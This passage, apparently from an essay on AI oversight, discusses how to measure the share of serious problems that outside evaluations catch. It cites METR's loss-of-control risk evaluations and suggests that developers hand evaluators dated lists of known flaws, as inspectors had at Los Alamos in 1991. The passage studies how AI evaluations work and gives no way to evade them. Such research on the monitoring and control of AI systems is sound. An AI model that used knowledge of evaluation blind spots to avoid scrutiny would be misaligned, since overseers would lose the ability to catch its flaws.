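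The catch rate for outside evaluations would be the share of serious problems that they found, but nobody knows how many problems existed, and published reports seldom establish who knew about a problem first. There are also very few cases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 model evaluations since January 2025, eight of them in partnership with the developer. Even if each of those eight models had one serious flaw and METR caught four, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

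Before an outside evaluation begins, developers could give a third party a dated list of the problems they already know about, which would make the comparison easier. The Energy Department's inspectors had something similar at Los Alamos in 1991. They used the laboratory's written self-assessment to count how many of their findings it had already identified. None of these AI evaluations came with such a list.
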